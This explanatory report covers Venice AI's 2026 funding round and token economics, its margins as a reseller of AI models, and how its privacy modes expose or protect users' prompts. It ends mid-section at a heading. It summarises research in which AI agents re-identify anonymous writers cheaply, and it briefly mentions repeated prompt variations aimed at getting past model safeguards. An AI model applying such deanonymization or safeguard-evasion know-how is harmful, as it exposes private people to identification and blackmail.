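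There were reasons to think so. Voorhees had funded the company himself, and its largest visible asset was the VVV it held. Weeks before the round, the crypto newsletter *This token is up 900%. Can it keep going?* said that no preferred shareholders were waiting to take value ahead of VVV holders. That stopped being reassuring on 1 July, when Venice gained outside shareholders. The newsletter had also noted, correctly, that VVV was "a token, not a share".

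The round took no legal rights from VVV holders, who had never had a vote or a claim on Venice's assets or revenue. But it increased the number of people with a reason to want Venice's money spent on something other than VVV. Forster and Koh conclude that the token is now secondary to the shares "in all regards".

If Venice spends $1 million on a burn, and the benefit spreads evenly over the remaining tokens, other holders gain about $630,000. Venice's treasury gains only about $370,000, because it holds about 37% of those tokens. If Venice had kept the cash, its shareholders would have had the full $1 million. On these assumptions, a burn costs shareholders 63 cents of every dollar spent, unless it attracts enough new customers or buyers of VVV to make up the difference.

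The new investors are less exposed to this conflict than an ordinary shareholder. If they exercise all their warrants, they will own about 8% of the tokens as well as 8.98% of the shares. A $1 million burn would then cost them about $64,000 through their shares and bring them about $81,000 through their tokens. But if they never exercise the warrants and keep only the grant, the same burn would leave them about $39,000 worse off. Their interests are therefore closer to those of VVV holders when the token does well than when it does badly, which is when holders would most want support.

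### How Voorhees and Qureshi replied

Voorhees responded most fully to the complaints about supply, pointing out that Venice had sold shares instead of treasury VVV and that the investors' tokens would be released slowly. His defence of the tokens' price was weaker because it ignored the value of the shares.

Voorhees responded to the worry that Venice would now neglect VVV by saying that it would keep cutting issuance and burning tokens, perhaps in larger amounts. Sixteen days after the round, Venice announced the burn on API credit in a post that, according to Plushcap's summary, called VVV "the capital asset of Venice". Whether or not Venice meant it as a reply to the critics, this was a real concession, because the rule links burns to sales as they happen. But Venice can withdraw the rule, and it still decides the size of the largest burns each month. Voorhees's replies give holders reasons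 to expect money from Venice but no right to it, and the lack of that right was their main complaint.

Qureshi argued on *The Chopping Block* that Venice is unlike Uniswap Labs. His argument addresses the broader question of whether a company should have both shares and a token. Two of the podcast's four regular hosts, Qureshi and Tom Schmidt, are partners at Dragonfly, according to Unchained, so both had an interest in the deal.

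People who distrust the combination of shares and tokens usually cite Uniswap. Its exchange consists of public programs on a blockchain, and holders of its UNI token can vote on how those programs work. Uniswap Labs, a private company with its own shareholders, developed the exchange and ran its main website. UNI holders could complain that a company was earning money from a system they were supposed to govern, while they received none of the fees. Uniswap later ended the division between Labs and a separate foundation in a reorganisation it called "unification", and began using fees for the benefit of UNI, as an earlier episode of Unchained's *The Chopping Block* discussed.

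Venice differs from this in ways that help Qureshi. It is an ordinary business that rents processors and sells subscriptions, and VVV holders never governed it, so they can't accuse the company of diverting income from a public system that belonged to them. VVV was also useful from the start because stakers could draw on their share of computing capacity whether or not Venice ever burned a token.

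The comparison with Uniswap is less reassuring for VVV holders. UNI holders had votes, and their position improved when Uniswap reorganised, but VVV holders have no vote they can use to press for a similar change. Showing that Venice didn't break a promise of ownership also doesn't settle whether VVV deserves a price that makes sense only if a large part of the company's success adds to the token's value.

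Vladimir Novakovski, the guest on the episode, said his crypto exchange, Lighter, uses a single ordinary US corporation and buys back its token by a programmed rule. Having one corporation removes the suspicion that a second company is collecting the profits, and the rule makes the buybacks more predictable than Venice's discretionary burns. This approach does not by itself make token holders shareholders.

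The panel also discussed Delaware law, under which many US startups incorporate. Directors of Delaware companies owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders, so people who own only tokens generally have to rely on their contracts. Venice could address much of the complaint by signing a contract that commits a fixed share of revenue to VVV for a set number of years. Its new shareholders would then bear the cost in any year when the company needed that money for processors.

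## How Venice earns money and what computing costs it

Venice gets its cash from app subscribers and from developers who use its API, and it seems to keep a much larger share of what subscribers pay. Forster and Koh estimate that the gross margin on subscriptions, the share of revenue left after paying to run the models, is about 50%. They estimate the markup on API requests at about 20%, which leaves Venice roughly 17 cents of each dollar. Both figures are an investment firm's estimates from August 2026, and Venice hasn't published accounts that would confirm them.

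### Where a subscriber's $18 goes

Venice's prices in November 2026 were the same as in August, according to CostBench's *All Venice AI Plans & Pricing*.

| Plan | Monthly price | Price per month, paid yearly | Credits included each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $18 | $15 | 100, worth $1 |
| Pro+ | $68 | $61.25 | 7,500, worth $75 |
| Max | $200 | $180 | 22,500, worth $225 |

A free plan allows about 10 text prompts and 15 image prompts a day. Pro gives unlimited text and 1,000 images a day. Users spend credits on extras such as video and some models from other companies.

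Forster and Koh estimate that about $9 of a Pro subscriber's $18 pays for computing. The other $9 has to cover salaries, marketing, payment fees and, in the first month, the $2 of VVV that Venice burns for each new Pro customer.

Venice can afford to offer unlimited text because each message costs little. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words and are unrelated to crypto tokens. On 1 December, Venice AI charged API customers $0.30 per million tokens sent to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, and $1.20 per million tokens in its answers. At those rates, a message with 2,000 tokens of earlier conversation and a 500-token answer costs about a tenth of a cent. A subscriber would have to send 250 such messages a day to use up $9 in a month.

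Venice has less room for profit on the expensive plans because they include more credit than they cost. If a Pro+ customer spends all $75 of credit on models that Venice marks up by 20%, Venice pays $62.50 for the computing and keeps $5.50 of the $68 monthly price. If the customer pays yearly, Venice loses $1.25 a month. By the same calculation, Venice gains $12.50 a month on Max with monthly billing and loses $7.50 a month with yearly billing. Venice can therefore earn a 50% margin across all subscriptions only if many of these customers leave credit unused.

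Few people choose those plans. The average new subscription costs $23.06 a month, according to Forster and Koh, which means that 90% to 97% of new subscribers take Pro. Even so, the two expensive plans bring in roughly 25% to 30% of the revenue from new subscribers.

Some Pro customers pay for both a subscription and separate credits. In *New Subscription Tier*, a request on Venice's feedback board, a subscriber described paying $20 a month for Pro and then buying credits to use Claude and Grok. The subscriber had joined to avoid giving payment details to Anthropic, xAI or OpenAI, and made little use of the plan's unlimited models. The subscriber found this inefficient, but it is profitable for Venice, which collects the subscription fee and supplies little computing in return.

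### What Venice keeps from an API request

Suppose a developer's agent sends a million text tokens of documents to Google's Gemini 4 Argon and gets 100,000 back. Google Cloud charges $4 per million tokens in and $20 per million out, or $6 for this request. Venice charges $5 and $25, or $7.50. Venice keeps the $1.50 difference, of which 37.5 cents goes to burning VVV if the developer bought the credit with cash.

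Venice's markup here is 25% of Google's price, or 20% of its own. Forster and Koh call their figure a "pricing margin", so they may have meant 20% of the sale price. They also compared Venice's public prices with the developers' public prices, but Venice may pay the developers a different amount. OpenAI, for example, might give it a volume discount. When Venice runs DeepSeek's models itself, its main cost is renting processors, regardless of what DeepSeek charges its own customers. A rented processor costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so the margin depends on how much Venice uses it.

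Venice has also cut some prices since their estimate. In late September it charged $6.25 per million input tokens and $37.50 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the price tracker ModelCompare (2026). By 1 December it had cut those prices by 20%, to $5 and $30, and had cut its prices for GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro by the same proportion. Removing a 25% markup would produce the same 20% cut. Venice's December price for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also matches the price that DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing* gives for another reseller.

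Venice therefore seems to have dropped most or all of its markup on some OpenAI and Anthropic models, while keeping a 25% markup on Gemini 4 Argon. It still spends 5% of credit purchases on VVV, so it would lose money on any model it sells without a markup unless the developer gives it a discount.

Competition is a likely reason for the cuts. OpenRouter also gives developers access to many companies' models through one API, and it charges a flat fee of about 5%, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. Developers who cared only about price had little reason to pay Venice's 25%. OpenRouter handles about 250 trillion text tokens a month, while SiliconANGLE reported 1.3 trillion for Venice in July.

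The burns give a rough idea of how much API credit Venice sells. Forster and Koh's figures imply that it burns about $1 million of VVV a year under the 5% rule, which corresponds to $20 million of credit. If their July data covered only the half-month after the rule began, annual credit sales would be about $42 million. Video makes up a tiny fraction of requests but an outsized share of credit revenue, because each clip takes so much computing.

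### Revenue, profit and the price of the company

The Block reported that Venice had annualized revenue of over $70 million when it announced the round. Annualized revenue scales up the revenue of a recent short period to a full year, so Venice had not necessarily earned $70 million in the previous 12 months. The higher of Forster and Koh's two figures, published on 19 August, is over $100 million. No later figure seems to be public.

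A rise from $70 million to $100 million in seven weeks would be very fast. Forster and Koh counted 1,596 new subscribers a day, paying an average of $23.06 a month. Seven weeks at that pace would add $21.6 million of annualized revenue if nobody cancelled. At least another $8 million would have had to come from API sales or extra credits. That is possible, but the $70 million figure may have been a few months old when Venice announced the round.

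The company said it became profitable in the first quarter of 2026, but didn't say whether that was after all expenses or how it accounted for tokens given to staff. The estimates make the claim believable. With $100 million of revenue and API sales of $20 million to $42 million, Forster and Koh's margins would leave Venice $36 million to $43 million a year after running the models. With $70 million of revenue, they would leave $21 million to $28 million. Paying 45 employees an average of $300,000 each would cost $13.5 million, and burns at July's rate cost $5.4 million. Marketing could use up the rest, but a company this small can break even without a huge margin.

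The table compares these revenue figures with the announced valuation and with the $724 million that the investors' price would imply if the tokens were worth nothing. Both revenue figures are minimums, so the actual multiples could be lower than those shown.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Multiple at $1 billion | Multiple at $724 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | $70 million | 14.3 | 10.3 |
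| 19 August 2026 | $100 million | 10.0 | 7.2 |

Stripe, the payments company, was reportedly in talks to buy OpenRouter for about $10 billion, or 71 times Sacra's estimate of $140 million in annualized revenue in July. That multiple is far higher than Venice's, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenRouter's revenue is mostly its 5% fee, while Venice's probably includes the money it passes on to OpenAI and other suppliers.

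If OpenRouter counted everything its customers spend on models, its revenue would be about $2.8 billion, and its reported takeover price would be only 3.6 times that. Comparing what each company keeps is fairer. Venice's $1 billion valuation was 23 to 48 times its estimated gross profit, depending on the revenue figure and the share of API sales. OpenRouter's price was 71 times its fees, which were growing by 29% a month. Venice's valuation doesn't look extravagant by comparison, although using a reported takeover price as the standard is generous to Venice.

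### What 1,596 new subscribers a day would mean

Each day's new subscribers add about $36,800 of monthly revenue. If Venice kept up that pace for a year and nobody left, it would gain 582,540 subscribers paying $161 million a year.

Some subscribers cancel, but Venice has not published how many. At this pace, about 48,500 people join each month. The subscriber count stops growing once as many people cancel each month as join, so the cancellation rate determines how large the business can get.

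| Share cancelling each month | Subscribers when growth stops | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 971,000 | $269 million |
| 10% | 485,000 | $134 million |
| 20% | 243,000 | $67 million |
| 40% | 121,000 | $34 million |

The same daily figure is therefore consistent with a company that has room to grow several times over or one that is about to shrink. Revenue doesn't show which is true either. If all revenue other than API sales comes from subscriptions, and the number of subscribers is steady, the published figures imply that 17% to 49% of subscribers cancel each month. If the number is growing, the cancellation rate is lower.

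Forster and Koh worked out the mix of plans from the VVV that Venice burns for each new subscription, but these burns don't show cancellations. Their average of $23.06 also assumes monthly prices, so it is slightly too high if some customers pay yearly.

### How many people use Venice

Venice said it reached 3 million users in April 2026, and SiliconANGLE reported more than 3.5 million registered users in July. Forster and Koh wrote in August that it served more than 4 million "active users". The three figures look like one count of registered accounts growing over time, and "active" is probably a mistake. In the same analysis, Forster and Koh reported just over 850,000 unique visitors to the website, which is hard to reconcile with 4 million active users, though they gave no period for the figure and it may exclude people who use only the phone app.

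Far fewer people appear to use Venice each day than have registered. Crypto AI Tracker, an unofficial site, listed about 50,000 daily active users in March 2026. Its figures may have been out of date, because it also listed only 1.3 million registered users, less than half the number Venice announced a month later. But even if the true daily figure were several times 50,000, it would be a small minority of registered users.

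The number of paying customers is also uncertain. If each subscriber pays $23.06 a month, Venice would need about 210,000 to 290,000 subscribers, or 5% to 7% of 4 million accounts, to earn $58 million to $80 million a year from subscriptions.

Most of Venice's paying customers use ordinary money. TechCrunch reported that about 8% of its users pay in crypto. Public discussion of the company focuses mostly on its tokens, but its revenue comes mainly from people who use Venice like any other app.

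### Agents and OpenClaw

Voorhees expects agents to outnumber human customers, and Venice lets them pay without a person opening an account. According to the developer documentation of Base, the blockchain network Venice's tokens run on, an agent can identify itself with a crypto wallet instead of an API key. If its balance is too low, Venice's server returns a "payment required" error code and a list of ways to pay. The agent's software picks one, signs the payment and can then continue.

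Venice also reaches agents through OpenClaw, an open-source program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for people. OpenClaw has no model of its own, so users have to choose a provider. Earlier in 2026, Voorhees announced that Venice was a recommended provider. yyctrader reported in *Venice AI Surges Above $600 Million Valuation* that VVV rose 35% that day.

This is an inexpensive way for a company with few salespeople to reach customers, and agents use far more text tokens than people do. But nobody has published how much revenue OpenClaw brings Venice. OpenClaw's maintainers can recommend another provider, and users can switch by changing a setting.

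Venice's total volume is not clear evidence of lasting growth from agents either. Crypto AI Tracker cites a 10 February post in which Voorhees put usage at 45 billion text tokens a day, double the figure six days earlier. That is about 1.35 trillion a month, slightly more than the 1.3 trillion Venice reported in July. Volume was therefore flat for nearly five months, unless February was a brief peak or Venice used an old figure in July.

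### Suppliers that are also competitors

Venice wants to become a mainstream rival to OpenAI and Anthropic, Christopher wrote in *Venice's Plan to Take on OpenAI*, a preview of an interview with Venice executives. Venice also buys from both companies, so when a Venice customer uses Claude, Venice pays Anthropic, which sells the same model in its own app without covering a reseller's costs.

Suppliers can also change Venice's costs at short notice. Until 30 November 2026, Google gave back half the price of Gemini 4 Argon as credits, which cut the effective price to $2 per million input text tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The next day it rose to $4 and $20. A reseller that had based its own price on the promotion would have had to raise it sharply or sell at a loss.

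Open-weight models reduce this dependence but bring in less money per request. On Venice, sending a million text tokens and getting 100,000 back costs $12 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 42 cents with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If Venice earned a 20% markup on both, it would keep $2 from the first and 7 cents from the second.

OpenRouter's revenue per text token fell by about 60% as developers moved easier tasks to cheaper models, though its total revenue still grew because volume rose. Unlike a pure reseller, Venice can lower its own cost of running those models.

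### The data centre

Voorhees said owning processors would raise margins and secure capacity in "the coming resource squeeze". A company that leases graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, pays for the hardware, the electricity and the owner's profit. It also risks a higher price, or no capacity at all, when the lease ends. A company that buys its own GPUs avoids paying that profit but has to pay for the hardware up front.

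These round numbers illustrate the saving but are not Venice's own. Suppose a GPU costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, lasts four years, and needs 50 cents an hour of electricity, space and maintenance. Renting the same GPU costs $2.50 an hour. Over four years, or about 35,000 hours, renting costs $87,500 and owning costs $57,500, a saving of 34%.

That saving depends on keeping the GPU busy. If Venice needed it less than about 66% of the time and could rent by the hour, renting would be cheaper. Falling rental prices are another risk. If the rate dropped to $1 an hour after the first year, four years of renting would cost about $48,000, over $9,000 less than buying. A sensible compromise would be to own enough GPUs for ordinary demand and rent more at peak times.

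At $100 million of revenue, Forster and Koh's margins imply that Venice spends $57 million to $64 million a year on running models, including payments to closed-model developers. If $30 million of that went to renting GPUs at $2.50 an hour each, Venice would be renting about 1,370 of them around the clock. Buying that many would cost $55 million. With that cost spread over four years, Venice would save about $10 million a year, raising its gross margin by about ten percentage points.

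On these assumptions, the round is large enough to matter, but buying the GPUs would use most of it, leaving little for the acquisitions, hiring and new markets that Venice also plans to fund. Owning GPUs wouldn't save money on requests that Venice passes to OpenAI or Anthropic. If customers started to prefer closed models, Venice could end up with idle hardware.

Venice will also be a very small buyer. Volta, a startup that rents out AI computing, raised $300 million and lined up another $5 billion in financing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia and Dell back AI cloud startup Volta at a $2.4bn valuation*). Together, these are about 80 times Venice's round. Companies of that size can probably get better prices for chips and electricity, and may pass some of the savings on to their customers. Venice is more likely to use part of an existing building than to put up its own.

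In mid-August, Forster and Koh still described the GPU purchases as a plan. Venice doesn't appear to have announced a site, size or opening date since.

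## Privacy through a proxy and promises not to keep data

Until Venice opens its own data centre, other companies' machines will process its customers' prompts. Because a model can only process readable text, whoever runs the machine can normally read the prompts too. Venice offers four privacy modes to deal with this. TEE and E2EE use secure hardware, and E2EE adds encryption from the user's device. Anonymous and Private modes depend on Venice hiding who sent a prompt and on companies keeping their promises about deleting it.

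### From the browser to the model and back

Suppose a nurse at a small rural hospital opens Venice in her browser. She has just learned that she has epilepsy, and last week the hospital suspended her after she reported a dosing error. She asks whether she has to tell her employer about the diagnosis and whether the suspension was legal.

Her browser encrypts the question with TLS, which also protects online banking, and sends it to Venice's proxy, a server that relays requests. Her internet provider can see that she is connected to Venice but can't read what she wrote. The proxy decrypts the question, and Venice's software handles it in readable form. Venice also has her IP address, which identifies her internet connection, and her account if she has signed in. The proxy then sends the text over another encrypted connection to the company that runs her chosen model, without identifying her.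 The answer comes back by the same route.

| Where the text is | Who can read it | Who knows the nurse sent it |
|---|---|---|
| Her browser | Anyone using her unlocked device | Anyone using her unlocked device |
| The connection to Venice | Nobody | Her internet provider knows only that she uses Venice |
| Venice's proxy | Venice | Venice |
| A closed model, in Anonymous mode | The model's developer or its licensed host | Nobody, unless the text gives her away |
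| An open-weight model, in Private mode | The company that hosts the model | Nobody, unless the text gives her away |

Venice is the only company on this route that handles both the nurse's question and her identity. According to Venice's *Privacy*, the proxy relays prompts and answers without storing or logging them "for normal inference". If that is true, Venice holds her name and question together only until she gets her answer, but nothing on her screen would show her if it were false.

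Venice promises more than this on some of its help pages. According to *Where do you save my personal information and conversation of data?*, the company's servers never receive the prompts in a user's browser. That can't be literally true, because every prompt passes through the proxy, which is one of those servers. Venice can reasonably claim only that its servers don't keep the text.

### Chat history in the browser

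Venice encrypts the chat history it stores in the user's browser, and its *Who can access my data and chat conversations?* concludes from this that only the user can read it.

The arrangement addresses much of what worries Proudman, since Venice would have no archive of the nurse's conversations for anyone to steal or disclose.

It protects her less well from people who can get to her computer. Her browser has to decrypt the history to display it, so someone who picks up her unlocked laptop can read it too. So can malicious software or a browser extension she has allowed to read the pages she visits. For a person hiding a diagnosis from a partner or an abusive relative, a copy on a shared computer may be more dangerous than one on a company's server.

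She can also lose the history. Venice warns that the browser may wipe it at any time and advises users to save anything important elsewhere. In February 2025, Venice (2025) added a setting to request that the browser keep old chats when it frees up space, but the browser can deny the request. Because each browser stores its own history, a conversation on her laptop doesn't automatically appear on her phone.

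The history also leaves the device when the nurse resumes a conversation. Models don't remember earlier messages, so a chat app normally sends the previous conversation again with each new question. If she returns to the chat a week later to ask about unpaid wages, her diagnosis goes through the proxy to the model again. If she has switched from an open-weight model to Claude, Anthropic receives the earlier discussion too. She can avoid this by starting a new chat.

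### Anonymous mode

Venice uses Anonymous mode for models it can't host. OpenClaw's documentation lists Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as Anonymous. It also lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max and Plus, although Alibaba lets anyone download other Qwen models. Customers therefore have to check each model's privacy label rather than go by the brand.

If the nurse chooses Claude Fable 5, Venice sends her question to Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't receive her name, email address or card number unless she types them into the chat. Someone searching Anthropic's records for her name wouldn't find an account, which is an advantage over using Anthropic's own app.

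Anthropic still keeps what she wrote. Under its *Covered Models*, Anthropic retains prompts and answers from its most capable models, including every version of Fable, for at least 30 days on every platform that offers them. It then deletes this data unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt hoping one will get past the model's safeguards.

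Automated systems scan the retained text. Anthropic employees cannot read it by default, but if the systems flag it, a small group of approved reviewers can, and a log records each access. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with a zero data retention agreement, according to its *API and data retention*. The systems are unlikely to flag the nurse's question about employment law, but they might flag a follow-up question about how large an overdose would have killed the patient.

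Anthropic makes limited exceptions to the 30-day rule. It lets some organisations use Fable without retention for their own internal applications while it develops an alternative. Some products built on Claude may also offer this option to eligible business customers. Venice may have negotiated better terms, but neither published exception seems to cover an individual on an $18 plan.

How long other developers keep prompts varies widely. Kagi, a search company that, like Venice, passes its users' questions to outside models, lists the periods that apply to its service in *LLMs & Privacy*. Venice's contracts may differ.

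| Company running the model | Example | How long it keeps prompts from Kagi |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic or Amazon | Claude Fable 5.2 | 30 days, or 2 years if flagged |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 30 days |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 30 days |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 24 hours |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 24 hours or up to 30 days, depending on the Google service |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | No period given |
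| Fireworks.ai, Together.ai or DeepInfra | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not stored |

According to Kagi, none of these companies trains its models on the prompts. But a customer who cares about deletion would do better with Gemini 4 Argon than with Grok 4.7, and Venice labels both "anonymized". In *3rd Party Model Data Training*, a request on Venice's feedback board, a customer asked the company to mark which anonymous models come with zero data retention and cited Kagi as a good example.

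A proxy can obtain stricter terms from model providers. DuckDuckGo, a search company whose Duck.ai service also hides users' identities, says that all its model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to delete prompts and answers immediately. But OpenAI has to approve each customer for zero data retention, and approved customers are responsible for making sure that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. Venice may find this difficult because it advertises few restrictions and promises not to keep prompts.

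### Private mode

In Private mode, which Venice uses for open-weight models, the company that runs the model also promises to delete the text. If the nurse chooses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and an independent company hosts it, DeepSeek receives nothing, because the host has its own copy of the model. The host processes her question and, under its contract, deletes it once the answer is complete.

The host still needs the question in readable form. NEAR AI (2026), which sells secure hardware used in Venice's TEE mode and so has a commercial interest here, correctly points out that most inference exposes prompts to the provider while the model is running. Own Your Mind's *Why Private AI Inference Is the Next Infrastructure Battle* compares Private mode to a courier who removes the sender's address from a confidential document. The recipient reads the document and promises not to photocopy it.

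It matters who receives the text, and Venice has been vague about this. If Venice rents bare machines and installs its own software, it decides what that software records, and the machines' owner would have to make a deliberate effort to copy anything. If Venice buys finished answers from a host, the host's software handles the text, and Venice relies on the host to configure it properly. Venice's descriptions could fit either arrangement. An older page described sending requests to processors at "a collection of decentralized providers", while the current documentation refers to "zero-data-retention infrastructure".

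In *no bs answer, please*, a post on Venice's feedback board, a customer asked whether Venice itself ran open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi or passed requests to another provider, possibly GLM's own developer, Z.ai. The customer had liked Venice's versions of the models best but had cancelled a Pro subscription because the answers on privacy became harder to follow the more the customer read. Venice could settle the matter by publishing a list of hosts for each model, so that customers could judge whether they trusted those companies.

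There are reasons to think most hosts keep their word. They sell zero data retention to many customers besides Venice, including Kagi, and would lose business if a leak proved they had stored prompts. Storing prompts also costs money and gives hackers something to steal. But Venice's contract helps only if Venice discovers a violation, and a host could copy text without leaving any sign in the answer. NHI Mgmt Group notes that providers can change how they handle data without changing what the user experiences.

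### Whether anyone has checked

An outside auditor can test some of these promises. DuckDuckGo hired the security firm Securitum to verify that its VPN, a service that hides users' internet traffic, keeps no logs of their activity. According to DuckDuckGo, Securitum inspected the technical systems, reviewed the company's own source code and analysed the live service between October 2025 and January 2026, and confirmed the no-logs policy.

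No comparable audit of Venice seems to be public. The most useful one would examine the proxy, because Venice handles both the user's identity and the readable text there. An auditor could check whether the software writes prompts to disk, which employees could switch on logging, and especially whether error reports include prompts by accident. The auditor would also have to visit the hosts to test Private mode properly, and the result would hold only until somebody changed the software.

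### Identifying people from what they write

Both modes remove the sender's name from the request but leave the text unchanged. The nurse mentioned a rural hospital, a dosing error, a suspension last week and a new epilepsy diagnosis, so a colleague who saw the message would know who wrote it.

Strangers can now do the same kind of detective work cheaply. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents descriptions of people drawn from their writing and asked the agents to identify the people by searching the web. Their largest test of this kind used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and the researchers used the LinkedIn links to check the agents' answers.

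The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise mostly declined to guess, so when it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

A second test used material closer to chatbot conversations. Anthropic had published interviews that an AI conducted with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research. The agent correctly identified 9 people (27%), got 2 wrong, and refused or gave up on 22. Li had earlier identified 6 of 24 (25%) from the same collection. In both cases, the researchers had to judge the matches by hand because they had no list of correct answers.

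The team also tested a cheaper method that doesn't need a separate web search for every person. A model extracts clues from each person's writing, software finds similar profiles in a database, and a stronger model compares the best candidates. With settings strict enough that 99% of its matches were correct, this method linked 45.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older technique that didn't use language models. At the same accuracy, it found only 2.8% of matches between people's accounts across different film discussion groups on Reddit, where users evidently reveal less than people who write about their work.

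The nurse would probably be harder to find than most of these people. The Hacker News users had written many posts and had publicly linked their accounts to their real names. The scientists had published papers that an agent could match with their descriptions of their research. An AI developer that receives requests through Venice should see separate conversations with no label connecting them to the same person, which gives it less evidence than years of posts would. But if a local newspaper had reported the dosing error, one conversation could be enough to identify the nurse.

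The low price could also attract blackmailers. At $1 to $4 each, trying to identify who wrote 10,000 stolen conversations would cost $10,000 to $40,000, and a blackmailer would need to identify only a few of the writers to profit. Anthropic or a host has no obvious reason to do this to its customers, so the main risk is that someone else obtains the text. That risk is greater when a developer keeps prompts for 30 days than when a host deletes them at once.

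The nurse can reduce the risk herself by leaving out details that don't affect the answer. A model needs the name of the state she works in to explain her rights, but it doesn't need the size of the hospital or the date of the suspension.

### What Venice knows without the text

Venice needs some information about each request to run the service, bill for it and prevent abuse. Its documentation lists what it may process:

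- account or wallet identifiers, and identifiers for API keys
- the time of each request, its ID and the model the customer chose
- the number of text tokens, the amount billed and the customer's usage limits
- the IP address and information about the browser or device
- logs of events in the product

This is metadata, information about a request other than its content. The list is longer than the one in Venice's help pages, which give only an email address and an IP address as identifying information. The difference is partly one of definition, since a token count doesn't identify anyone by itself. But Venice's billing and usage records combine account identifiers with times, models and token counts, and those combinations can be revealing. For example, a record of long conversations at three in the morning, starting the day after a hospital appointment, can suggest that the user is worried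 about their health, even without the text of the conversations.

Two outside companies also have registered users' email addresses. Venice uses Clerk to handle logins and Customer.io to send email and track events such as logging in.

Users can limit the information Venice is able to record about them. Bankless, a crypto publication, reported that the free tier required neither an account nor an email address, and a VPN would hide the user's usual IP address. Paying in crypto avoids sharing a card number but isn't necessarily more private. Anyone can see payments on a public blockchain, so someone with a wallet identifier from Venice's records could trace years of transactions, and from there find an exchange that has the owner's name.

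### What a court could compel

US law protects the text of a conversation more strongly than the records about it. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and answers are both "contents of electronic communications" under the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, so police would need a warrant to get them. Courts have not yet settled how the law applies to AI companies, but they have treated search queries as contents. Federal agents' decision to get warrants for users' data from OpenAI and xAI also supports the argument.

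A federal agency can issue an administrative subpoena without a judge's approval to seek a customer's name, address, IP address, length of service and session times, but not the content of communications, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The company can refuse, and the agency then has to give up or persuade a court to enforce the request.

If investigators took an interest in the nurse, they could subpoena her email address, her IP address and the times she used Venice. A warrant for her past conversations should produce nothing from Venice in either mode, provided the company deletes what it says it deletes. Google set a good precedent for this approach. Warrants for the identities of everyone near a crime scene once made up over a quarter of all the US warrants it received. After Google changed how it stored location data, it could no longer comply with them. As Pfefferkorn explains,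 the redesign protected users whatever the courts later decided.

In Anonymous mode, investigators can also go to the developer. They may have only a piece of text and want to know who wrote it, as in the OpenAI case, where the warrant asked the company to find a user from known prompts. OpenAI's response to a warrant can include inputs and outputs from its services, according to Stanford CIS (2025). If Anthropic received the same demand for the nurse's question within the 30 days, it would find the text but name Venice as the customer.

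Investigators could try to match the two companies' records. If Anthropic's copy showed a question of 1,912 text tokens arriving at 14:03:22 and an answer of 604, they could ask Venice which account made a request of that size to that model at that moment. Venice's reported volume of 1.3 trillion text tokens a month would be about 200 requests a second if each used 2,500 tokens, and only some of those would go to any one model. Two requests in the same second would rarely have the same token counts. The nurse would lose her anonymity even though Venice had never stored her text. Neither company's documentation describes such a search, and it would require legal demands on both. Venice could make matching harder by keeping only daily totals for each account, but its usage records include timestamps.

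Private mode closes off this route if the host deletes the text, because there is nothing to match. It doesn't prevent surveillance that begins before the nurse asks her question. US courts can authorise the police to intercept communications as they happen, though the conditions are stricter than for a search warrant. Venice's proxy handles readable text in every mode except E2EE. It is less clear how far a court could make Venice change its software to record one customer.

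There seems to be no public record of a legal demand on Venice, but that is weak evidence that there have been none, since a court can forbid a company to disclose an order. Users have asked Venice to publish a warrant canary, a regularly updated statement that it has received no secret demands. If Venice stops updating it, readers can suspect that it has received one. The request, *Warrant Canary*, is still in Venice's backlog. The draft that a user posted with it would need editing, because it describes Venice as a "zero-knowledge platform" that can't access prompts, which is true of E2EE mode but not of Anonymous or Private mode.

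If the nurse sues the hospital, the hospital's lawyers may not need to approach Venice or Anthropic. Each side in a US civil case generally has to hand over the relevant documents it has, and the only complete copy of her conversations is on her laptop. Deleting them once she expects a lawsuit could damage her case.

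## Privacy through secure hardware and encryption

In March 2026, Venice added trusted execution environment (TEE) and end-to-end encryption (E2EE) modes for people who don't want to rely on the promises behind its Anonymous and Private modes. Both new modes run the model in hardware designed to keep the machine's operator from accessing the data, but only E2EE mode also prevents Venice from reading the user's question.

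Two outside companies, NEAR AI Cloud and Phala Network, operate the hardware. Venice named them in its change log, and both confirmed the arrangement in posts on 19 March.

### What the hardware isolates

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor seals off from the server's operating system and from the people who run it. Venice's *TEE & E2EE Models*, a guide for developers, lists Intel TDX and NVIDIA Confidential Computing as the technologies that Venice's TEEs use.

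Intel TDX protects a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer while running on a host computer. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the host can start the machine or shut it down but can't read the data in its memory.

TDX doesn't cover GPUs, but NVIDIA's technology extends the isolation to them. According to Phala's *GPU TEE Deep Dive*, the GPU can't read the virtual machine's memory directly, so the two exchange encrypted data through a shared area. Someone watching that area would see only unreadable ciphertext.

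### What attestation proves

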